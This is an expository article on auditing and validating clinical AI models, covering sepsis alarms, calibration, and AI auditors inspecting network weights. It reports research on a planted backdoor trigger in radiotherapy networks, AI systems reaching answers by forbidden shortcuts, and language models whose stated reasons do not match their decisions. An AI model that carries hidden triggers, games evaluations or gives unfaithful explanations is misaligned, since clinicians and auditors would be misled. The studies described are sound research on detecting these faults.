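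Only 68 of the 601 relationships (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard statistical search of the training data did better, at 28%, but its shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also passed a test on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the search. Nearly all of Astra's surviving relationships were also on the search's list. Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what the models contained beyond the familiar risk factors was noise.

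### Whether seeing the weights helps

Makers of commercial models often refuse to show anyone the weights. People disagree about how much this harms an audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor limited to queries will miss important faults. They want auditors to have documents, training data and *white-box access*, which means access to the weights and everything the model computes on the way to an answer.

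Before their stroke study, Liu and Yang (2026) compared access to a model's weights with access through queries alone in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and built an artificial relationship into some of the data, such as a risk that starts to climb once a laboratory value passes 6. When Astra read the weights without running code, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights and in 4 of 6 runs on networks with 3,457. When it could run code, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with queries alone as with the weights.

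Another of these networks had a more realistic fault. Its training labels left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home, so the network underestimated their risk. When it ran code, Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three with queries only. It raised one false alarm on a comparison network without the fault, in a run with the weights. In the later stroke study, Astra's formulas for the two clean neural networks were hardly better with the weights (an R² of 0.951) than without them (0.947).

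The wording of the request mattered more than access to the weights. In the earlier study, when Astra had no tools and only a one-sentence general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the question was too vague to have a unique answer. After the researchers told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An audit by a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which instructions and tools the model had.

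These results come from models with at most 25 inputs, where queries are easiest to use. An auditor can estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes 26 queries for 25 inputs, including one for the original patient. An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,177 queries, while an auditor with the weights can compute all the gradients in one pass. Casper and colleagues point out that gradients make it much easier to search for inputs that cause a model to fail, and that many query-based searches are slow ways of estimating them. Even for small networks, a limited number of queries may not be enough. Liu and Yang cite a study of radiotherapy networks in which a language model with limited queries and no calculator did worse than one reading the weights.

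With white-box access, an auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it didn't, but one with white-box access can test whether a user's politics can be worked out from the chatbot's internal values. If they can't, the chatbot has nothing to base the flattery on. The same test would suit a pneumonia program suspected of recognising hospitals. If nobody could work out the hospital from the program's internal values, that would be better evidence than a long series of queries that showed no fault.

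A developer who knows the test cases can also deliberately hide a fault by adjusting the model's answers to those cases without fixing it. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it. To address developers' worries about theft, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, so that the weights stay with the company.

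Auditors can misread the inside of a model too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues conclude that claims about the inside of a model need auditing themselves, and they warn that hospitals have no standard way to tell which ones to trust. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, in favour of queries, that an observed output is at least a fact about the model. It treats queries as the minimum an auditor needs and leaves open when more is necessary.

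An auditor with unlimited queries probably loses little by not seeing the weights of a risk score with a few dozen inputs. Casper and colleagues' case for access to weights is much stronger for language models and programs that read images. For simple and complex models alike, the documents and data may matter more than the weights. Astra could find the women farmers because sex, occupation and age were inputs to the network. Race was not an input to the care-management score, so Obermeyer's team would have needed outside data even if they had seen its weights.

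### Reasons that a model writes out

Language models can also generate written explanations of their answers, and many now write out their reasoning before answering. Doctors can read this far more easily than a heat map. But a model produces its reasons the same way it produces any other text, and they may not match what determined the answer. An auditor can test them by changing a fact in the case. If the answer changes but the reasons never mention that fact, they left out something that mattered. The reasons overstate a fact's importance if they dwell on it but changing it doesn't affect the answer.

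Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' justifications tend not to reflect how the models reached their answers. Similarly, the models in Basu's pilot study always acknowledged a patient's preference but often barely changed their advice. The reasons clinicians give after the fact can be equally unreliable, so an auditor of models or clinicians should compare the stated reasons with the decisions.

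An auditor can avoid the problem by judging a system's recorded steps and ignoring the reasons it gives. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about real hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems could search the record, run calculations and consult official policies, and the researchers logged every step. The systems were right in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers did not count right answers reached by a forbidden shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. In the worst system, about one right answer in five involved such a shortcut. The accuracy figures are less certain because the reference answers came mostly from a panel of AI models, which the researchers checked against doctors' verdicts on a sample.

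### Right diagnosis, unsafe steps

An unsound step during treatment can injure someone, while in a review of old records it wastes time. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the decisions AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis. They replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, a system saw only the results available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether to send the patient home. For instance, a system could fail to recommend a drug against blood clots on the first day and still name the right disease at the end.

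A language model rated each decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and clinicians rated a sample so that the researchers could adjust the figures. The researchers called a decision potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or more. They counted how often a system that reached an acceptable final diagnosis had made at least one such decision earlier.

| Source of cases | Number of cases | Acceptable diagnosis, but a potentially unsafe step before it |
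|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 55.2% |
| Heart patients at an American hospital | 96 | 76.2% |
| Published cases from several specialties | 108 | 39.6% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. The researchers ran seven systems on the Chinese cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but for the American records, privacy rules limited them to four systems they could host themselves.

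The percentages also count whole cases, and a longer case has more decisions that could be unsafe. The Chinese cases averaged 4.8 stages, the last of which was the final diagnosis. If each earlier decision had the same independent chance of being unsafe, a chance of about 19% would produce the 55.2%.

The harm was hypothetical, since nobody treated a patient on this advice. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was, although they had been told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. The language model and the clinicians disagreed more on potential harm than on any other rating. To find out whether doctors do better, raters would have to score doctors' decisions in the same cases without knowing who made them.

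Chen and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting 150 first errors. Just telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of them, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But the system made a new potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages 30.2% of the time after an explanation, compared with 19.7% after being told only to reconsider, so a doctor who corrects such a system cannot assume that its next recommendation is safe.

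## What external validation establishes

An auditor can query a model to learn what it outputs for almost any invented patient, but needs records of what happened to real patients to learn whether its outputs are right for them. *Internal validation* uses held-out patients from the same source as the training data. It can detect a model that has memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on something specific to one hospital. *External validation* tests the finished model on patients from another place, period or setting.

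### The procedure

The auditor first freezes the model and its decision threshold. A threshold chosen after the results are known will tend to suit those particular patients and will probably do worse on the next ones. The auditor also decides in advance which reference standard to use and how early a prediction must come to count.

The test patients should resemble those the model will be used on. For a sepsis alarm, that means every adult who came to the hospital over a period of months, including those whose diagnosis was uncertain. If the test includes only patients in septic shock and patients with a broken wrist, almost any model will correctly rank the first group as higher risk.

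The auditor then measures discrimination, calibration and net benefit, both overall and for each subgroup. To check calibration, the auditor groups patients by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of patients in that group who had the outcome. A common summary is the ratio of observed to expected events. If a model's predictions add up to 200 deaths and 130 patients die, the ratio is 0.65, so the model overstates the risk.

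The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on the number of patients who had the outcome, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose that 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the alarm caught 80 of them. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% plus or minus 8 points. A slightly more accurate method puts it at 71% to 87%. In a subgroup with 10 septic patients, of whom the alarm caught 8, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Where 3% of patients have sepsis, 100 cases take about 3,300 encounters. Finding 100 cases in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients would take about 33,000.

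A hospital also needs to know how many of its alarms will be right, and this depends on how common the disease is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity in two hospitals will be right less often in the one where sepsis is rarer. If the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 90%, a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis will get 56 correct alarms and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 38% of alarms are right. Where only 2% have sepsis, there will be 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. Nurses in the second hospital get about six false alarms for every correct one and may soon stop responding.

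### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. They identified sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by diagnosis codes supported by signs of inflammation and organ failure.

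An alert at a score of 6 or more gave these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the septic patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its benefit was smaller than these figures suggest, because staff were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time. If those 183 are the only benefit, the alerts were worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 37 times as bad as a false alarm. If all 843 septic patients it caught are counted, that ratio falls to about 7.

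Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, attributed the gap between Epic's AUC and his team's to Epic's billing-based label and to timing, and did not accuse the company of a miscalculation. The Michigan team had excluded scores that came after a clinician intervened. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, but hospitals had bought the alarm for early warning.

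Other hospitals got very different results with the same version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of one hospital network in which the alarm did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals that need a sepsis alarm most.

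#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company changed the label to the Sepsis-3 definition, which it told Becker's had not existed when it built the first version. It also replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic advised hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet.

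Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still did better when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the external results.

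| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 encounters | 6 | 26 | 14 | 6 |

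The last row applies the net-benefit formula to the study's figures, counting a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but ties for the lowest net benefit, mainly because so few of its patients have sepsis.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, the Michigan alarm would have caught well under 60% of cases. The researchers chose each threshold afterwards to give the same sensitivity at every site. This makes the sites easy to compare, but the researchers did not test how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

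Epic's advice about the first hour accounts for most of the excluded septic encounters. These patients met the definition of sepsis before the model had produced a usable score, so the alarm could not have helped them. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

Because each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, the study in effect tested four related models. It is good evidence that Epic's method of building them works better than the old method, but another hospital would get its own model and would have to test it. Nurses would still face many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silences repeat alerts.

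### The hip-fracture audit

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, led the validation of the hip-fracture program that Liu and colleagues used as their example of an audit. Her team had trained the program on more than 45,000 X-rays from the emergency department of the Royal Adelaide Hospital. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, the program found 95.5% of fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist among 13 doctors who read a smaller set of images. It correctly cleared 99.5% of unbroken hips, compared with 97% for the doctors. The program was clearly about as good as a specialist on these images, though its one-point lead over the best radiologist is too small to mean much.

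On X-rays from another hospital, the program still ranked broken hips above unbroken ones very well, but at its preset threshold it caught fewer of the fractures. For example, suppose that at the original hospital broken hips score between 0.6 and 0.9, unbroken ones score below 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. If another hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.2, broken hips score between 0.4 and 0.7. They all still rank above the unbroken ones, so the AUC remains perfect. But if the scores are evenly spread, a third of the fractures fall below the threshold.

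Besides the cluster of errors in abnormal bones, the audit found an extremely obvious fracture that the program had missed. Oakden-Rayner said that only the audit had detected these risks. About one in ten suspected hip fractures doesn't show on the first X-ray. A doctor would expect a program to do poorly on those and might order another scan, but wouldn't expect it to miss a plainly broken bone. A single miss barely changes the sensitivity, so the team could learn of it only by looking at the individual errors. The harm from such a miss depends on whether a doctor still reads every image, since any doctor who did would see the fracture.

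### Whether a model is ever "validated"

People often call a model "validated" once it has passed an external test. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that the word has no settled meaning and that readers may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurements vary from place to place and change over time.

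One example is a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, and its average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65. The researchers estimated that at a new hospital, the AUC would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87 and the ratio between 0.23 and 1.89. A new hospital might therefore see less than a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or nearly twice as many.

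Some of this variation comes from the patients rather than the model. Patients who are much alike are harder for any model to rank. A study of 104 models for heart disease found a median AUC of 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 on outside data, and about a third of the drop came from the outside patients being more similar to one another. In the Boston test of Epic's second version, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most of the encounters involved patients who went home the same day, few of whom had sepsis.

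Patients can differ as much between the wards of one hospital as between hospitals. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* tested which facts in the record were associated with sepsis. In the emergency department 95.1% of them were, but in intensive care only 37.7% were. Only lactate had a consistent association in all nine services. The comparison is rough because a service with fewer patients will show fewer significant associations. The learned models also held up better than the fixed scoring rules.

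Measurements vary in less visible ways. In a study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician had asked, because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy and some asked more thoroughly. A model can perform worse with more careful measurements because it was trained on rougher ones.

The clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers tracked its performance across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland.

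| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 2011 | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The patients became older and had more recorded illness while surgery and anaesthesia improved, so predicted mortality rose as actual mortality fell. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this discrepancy.

#### What one validation is still worth

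Taken literally, the argument applies to almost any medical test, since none has been tested on future patients. A hospital that wants to switch on an alarm next month faces the narrower question of whether it works for patients like its own. A recent local validation with enough cases can answer that fairly well. The Michigan study gave Michigan good reason to distrust an alert at a score of 6, regardless of the results at other hospitals.

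Van Calster and colleagues accept that if predicted and observed risks agree closely in a large enough sample, the predictions were appropriate in that setting. They recommend validating a model locally before a hospital uses it, and monitoring it afterwards. They say good results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one. They object to labelling a model permanently as "validated", and a claim that names the version, threshold, hospital and dates avoids that objection.

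Many models have never had a good external test. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review, covers seven models for patients who develop peritonitis, an abdominal infection, during dialysis. One had external validation by the reviewers' strict definition, and three by a looser one. None had prospective validation, which follows new patients forward in time, and nobody had tested whether using any of the models helped patients.

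### Errors in the reference standard

A validation is only as good as the reference standard it treats as correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The reference standard correctly labels 45 of them as ill but also labels 19 healthy people as ill, so it counts 64 cases. A perfect model would flag the 50 who are really ill. The auditor would credit it with finding 45 of the 64 cases, a sensitivity of 70%, and count the other 5 patients it flagged as false alarms. A model that copied the reference standard, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

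Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52. Half of the images were ones a program had called positive, so the set may have been harder than a normal day's work. Even so, a program's score could have differed noticeably depending on which radiologist it was compared with.

#### An answer key taken from case reports

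Tests of language models have the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, asked nine models 2,005 questions about cancer care. They built 1,586 questions from American treatment guidelines and took the other 419 from published reports of patients with bowel cancer. For those 419, they counted the treatment the patient's doctors had given as the correct answer.

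On 42.1% of the questions, none of the nine models gave the right answer. This happened on 35.7% of the guideline questions and 66.4% of the case reports. But doctors tend to publish cases because the treatment was unusual, so a model that recommended standard care could be marked wrong. When the researchers had the answer key audited, the case-report answers were clinically correct much less often than the guideline answers. They therefore report the two sets separately and treat the case reports as a test of whether a model can reproduce a doctor's decision. The combined 42.1% is harder to interpret, since about a third of the unsolved questions came from the case reports.

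The researchers also checked their scoring program against two oncologists, who agreed with it well (weighted kappas of 0.94 and 0.79). This shows that the program applied the scoring rules much as a doctor would. But a program can apply the rules perfectly with a wrong answer key, so the key needed its own audit.

#### Language models as judges

Expert verdicts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six such judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents, including discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients, in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They calculated that if a hospital had used the models instead of the experts, the models would have put 57.2% of ratings in a different category, chosen a different winner in 41.7% of head-to-head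 comparisons, and missed 10.2% of clinical errors.

Some of the disagreement was unrelated to medicine, since swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge. When a person wrote one summary and a model wrote the other, the reversals favoured the model's summary more often for all six judges. On the rating tasks, the judges differed most from the experts where the experts agreed most with one another, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the errors.

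All six were open-weight models, which a German hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. Larger commercial models may do better, and earlier studies in English reported good agreement with clinicians. But those studies mostly pooled their results, and a judge can agree well with clinicians on average while still missing dangerous errors. Any study that uses such judges should at least compare a sample of their verdicts with doctors' verdicts, as Chatrath and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did.

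#### Checking the standard

To detect a faulty reference standard, an auditor needs evidence from a different source. If an X-ray is unclear, a later scan or an operation can show whether the bone was fractured. Where no such evidence exists, several experts can judge each case separately, without seeing the model's output. In the Spanish BIAlert sepsis project, a team of specialists confirmed every case as it happened, which avoids the errors of billing codes but takes far more work. It takes less work to score the model against several definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did, and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

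### Treatment that changes the outcome

Even with a perfect reference standard, a hospital that acts on a model's predictions changes the outcomes used to validate them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack under their current care. Their doctors respond with a drug that halves the risk, so 100 patients have a heart attack instead of 200. The ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5, and an auditor who didn't know about the drug would conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. The AUC may also fall, because treatment brings the risk of the highest-risk patients closer to that of other patients.

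van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn that a hospital might withdraw a useful model for this reason. They suggest that it sheds new light on results like the low AUC at Michigan in 2021. That is possible in principle, but the different definition of sepsis and the removal of late scores are a likelier explanation, since Singh's team traced the gap to them.

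A sepsis alarm's alerts can also inflate its measured accuracy. The Sepsis-3 label depends on cultures and antibiotics, and a false alarm may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the record will then show a case of sepsis that the alarm predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, in which the new version was already sending alerts. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed since the new version's introduction. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had previously used the old version, so both rates could include such false cases.

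Running the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, removes the problem. But silent testing has to happen before the hospital starts using the model, and it cannot show how the model performs years later. Once the model is in use, an auditor needs records of which patients received extra treatment because of an alert. If an ethics committee thought it acceptable, it would be even better to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and check the predictions against their outcomes.

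### Accurate predictions and worse care

A model can also predict correctly and still harm patients because of how doctors use the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for cancer patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

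Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind and that all of them used to get radiotherapy.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Alive at six months, only slow tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups are easier to tell apart. An auditor who looked only at discrimination would report that the model had improved.

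Poor calibration would be a warning sign here, since the model predicted that 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. But an auditor might attribute the gap to sicker patients. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. That prediction would be correct under the new policy and would seem to justify withholding the treatment.

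van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration both before and after a hospital adopts a model is a bad sign for its usefulness. If the predictions stay correct, then either the model changed nobody's treatment or it did so only where treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals are messier, so the results show what can go wrong without showing how often it does.

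Similar loops could arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If a model estimates a lower chance for patients with a stem-cell transplant, they stop getting ECMO and more of them die. ECMO may later improve enough that these patients would do well on it, but the hospital will have no new cases to learn this from.

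*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent people from learning whether it was correct, even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction, but nobody can tell from that case whether the patient would have died anyway.

To find out whether a model improves care, a hospital has to compare patients' health with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster trial*, which randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of their colleagues' patients. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who has seen the model's advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier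 but less reliable.

American and European regulators have begun to ask for monitoring after a model enters use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues read their guidance as focusing on how well the model predicts. In the radiotherapy example, a hospital that monitored the AUC would have recorded an improvement.

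## Whether a fault can be corrected without causing another

When an audit or validation reveals a fault, the people deciding whether and how to change the model want to remove the fault without making the model worse at anything it already does well. If the model is a short formula, they can check this by arithmetic, just as anyone could work out how the switch to MELD 3.0 would alter a patient's liver score. In a learned model, the same parameters contribute to the scores of many kinds of patient, so a change meant for one group can affect others.

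### Six ways to change a model

| Change | What else may change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Move the decision threshold | The number of false alarms or missed cases | Sensitivity, specificity and workload |
| Recalibrate the scores | Calibration within groups, and who crosses a fixed threshold | Calibration overall and in each group |
| Change the label and retrain | Any patient's score | Everything, as for a new model |
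| Fine-tune on chosen cases | Any patient's score | The corrected cases and a broad sample of others |
| Remove an input and retrain | Any patient's score, as other inputs take over its role | Everything, including whether the fault has gone |
| Edit the weights | The score of any patient that depends on those weights | The corrected cases and a broad sample of others, on the software the hospital uses |

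Moving the threshold has the most predictable effect. If a hospital lowers it from 10% to 8%, decisions change only for patients with scores in between, and the hospital can list those patients from its records. But moving the threshold does not correct errors in how the model ranks patients. To catch an obvious fracture that a program scored at 1%, the hospital would need a threshold so low that the program would also flag many healthy hips.

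To recalibrate a model, an analyst usually fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Suppose a hospital recalibrates a model by replacing the log-odds x of each predicted risk with a + bx. As long as b is positive, patients keep their order and the AUC stays the same. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 6.3%. If the alarm threshold stays at 10%, only patients whose old predicted risk was at least 15.5% now trigger the alarm, so the hospital has in effect raised the threshold on the old scores from 10% to 15.5%.

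Recalibration can correct the average and create a fault in a smaller group. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk, but the true risk is 6% for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100. About 64 patients will have the outcome, so an analyst who looks only at the total will lower everyone's prediction to 6.4%. The model was right about the 100 higher-risk patients before the correction and now understates their risk by more than a third.

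Changing the label a model is trained to predict can remove the cause of a fault, as it did for the care-management score trained on cost. But retraining produces a new rule, which may treat a patient differently for reasons unrelated to the new label. The kidney models that D'Amour and colleagues trained with the same objective but different random seeds made different decisions about many patients.

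Removing an input corrects a fault only if the remaining inputs do not provide the same information. If Caruana's team had removed asthma from the pneumonia model and retrained it, the same dangerous pattern could have reappeared through records of inhaler prescriptions. The pattern would also have been harder to find, because the model would no longer have had a graph labelled "asthma".

### Removing leaked words from a discharge model

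In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried a finer version of this correction by removing certain words from clinical notes. They used the records of 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic hospital, after which 438 patients went home the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a small language model designed for medical text, to predict these next-day discharges from the notes.

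Staff often write their plans in the notes, such as "likely home" followed by a day. A model can then predict discharge by copying the plan, without learning anything about the patient's recovery. Cho and colleagues used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to the predictions. If a word was also on their list of discharge terms, which included "home" and "tomorrow", they masked it in the training notes. They then retrained the model with the same settings and tested it on unmasked notes.

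| | Original model | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting a 90% chance of next-day discharge for a patient who stays in hospital gives a squared difference of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a prediction of 60%. The retrained model made fewer confident mistakes. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, it correctly predicted 57 discharges and wrongly predicted about 29 others, while the original correctly predicted 68 and wrongly predicted about 43.

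Whether masking the staff's plan improved the model depends on what the hospital uses it for. If the hospital wants an independent opinion on who is fit to leave, it doesn't matter that the model lost some accuracy, because that accuracy came from the staff's own judgment. If the hospital only wants to predict how many beds will be free, the plan is legitimate evidence, and masking it made the model worse. Cho and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish leaked information from sound clinical planning.

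They also cannot be sure that removing these particular words caused the change, because they did not mask random words for comparison. A model may also predict a masked word from its neighbours. In the paper's example, masking removes "tomorrow" but leaves "likely home". Leaving out the notes might have been a simpler remedy, since boosted trees that used only coded data, such as procedures and age, had an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042.

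### Repairing radiotherapy networks with known faults

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, could tell exactly what each correction did, because they planted the faults themselves and wrote down the correct behaviour in full. Their networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. A request sets a dose for the tumour area, called the target, and limits for nearby organs, all measured in gray (Gy). Some combinations are impossible. The protocol required the network to send a request to a physicist and a physician if any of four rules applied, and otherwise to pass it to automated planning:

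- The dose that 95% of the target must receive is higher than the cap on its hottest spot.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the target for the plan to respect the jaw's limit.
- The limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- A goal names a structure that is missing from the patient's file.

The jaw rule takes a small calculation. Up to 5% of the target may receive less than the full dose, so the volume of jaw that must receive it is

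forced volume = jaw inside the target − 0.05 × target volume

No plan can succeed when more than 0.1 cc of jaw must get the full target dose and that dose exceeds the jaw limit. For example, if a 150 cc target contains 15.3 cc of jaw, the plan can spare 7.5 cc, but the other 7.8 cc must get the full dose. If the target dose is 66.5 Gy and the jaw limit is 53.1 Gy, no plan can succeed.

#### How the faults got in

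Nusrat and Nusrat planted every fault through the training data. For some networks, each training request that broke the jaw rule also broke the hot-spot rule. A network could then ignore the jaw and still get every training request right, a shortcut like the portable scanner in the pneumonia example. When tested on requests that broke only the jaw rule, these networks sent all of them to automated planning. Nusrat and Nusrat hid each of the other three rules in the same way.

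A fifth group of networks learned an outdated spinal cord rule that was 3 Gy too lax. A sixth learned a hidden trigger that let through requests with a missing structure if the target measured between 212 and 216 cc. The researchers trained three networks for each fault, making 18 faulty networks, and three healthy ones. Each network had 433 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It received the protocol and a printed list of the parameters, but had no test requests and could not run code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe any departure, and return the smallest set of changes that would correct it. The researchers then checked its claims and edits on about 420,000 invented requests.

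#### What the edits did

Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). These included all 15 with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold, but only one of the three with a trigger. Claude's edits repaired all 16, and the typical repair changed three parameters.

The spinal cord fault shows how so small an edit can work. In these networks, a unit compares the lowest achievable cord dose with the requested limit. If the limit is d Gy too low, the unit switches on when

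w × d / 10 + b > 0

where w is a weight and b a constant called the bias. The unit therefore switches on at d = −10b / w. With a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.26, for example, it ignores any shortfall below 2.6 Gy. Setting the bias to zero makes it respond to every shortfall. Claude's repairs of this fault changed between one and three biases.

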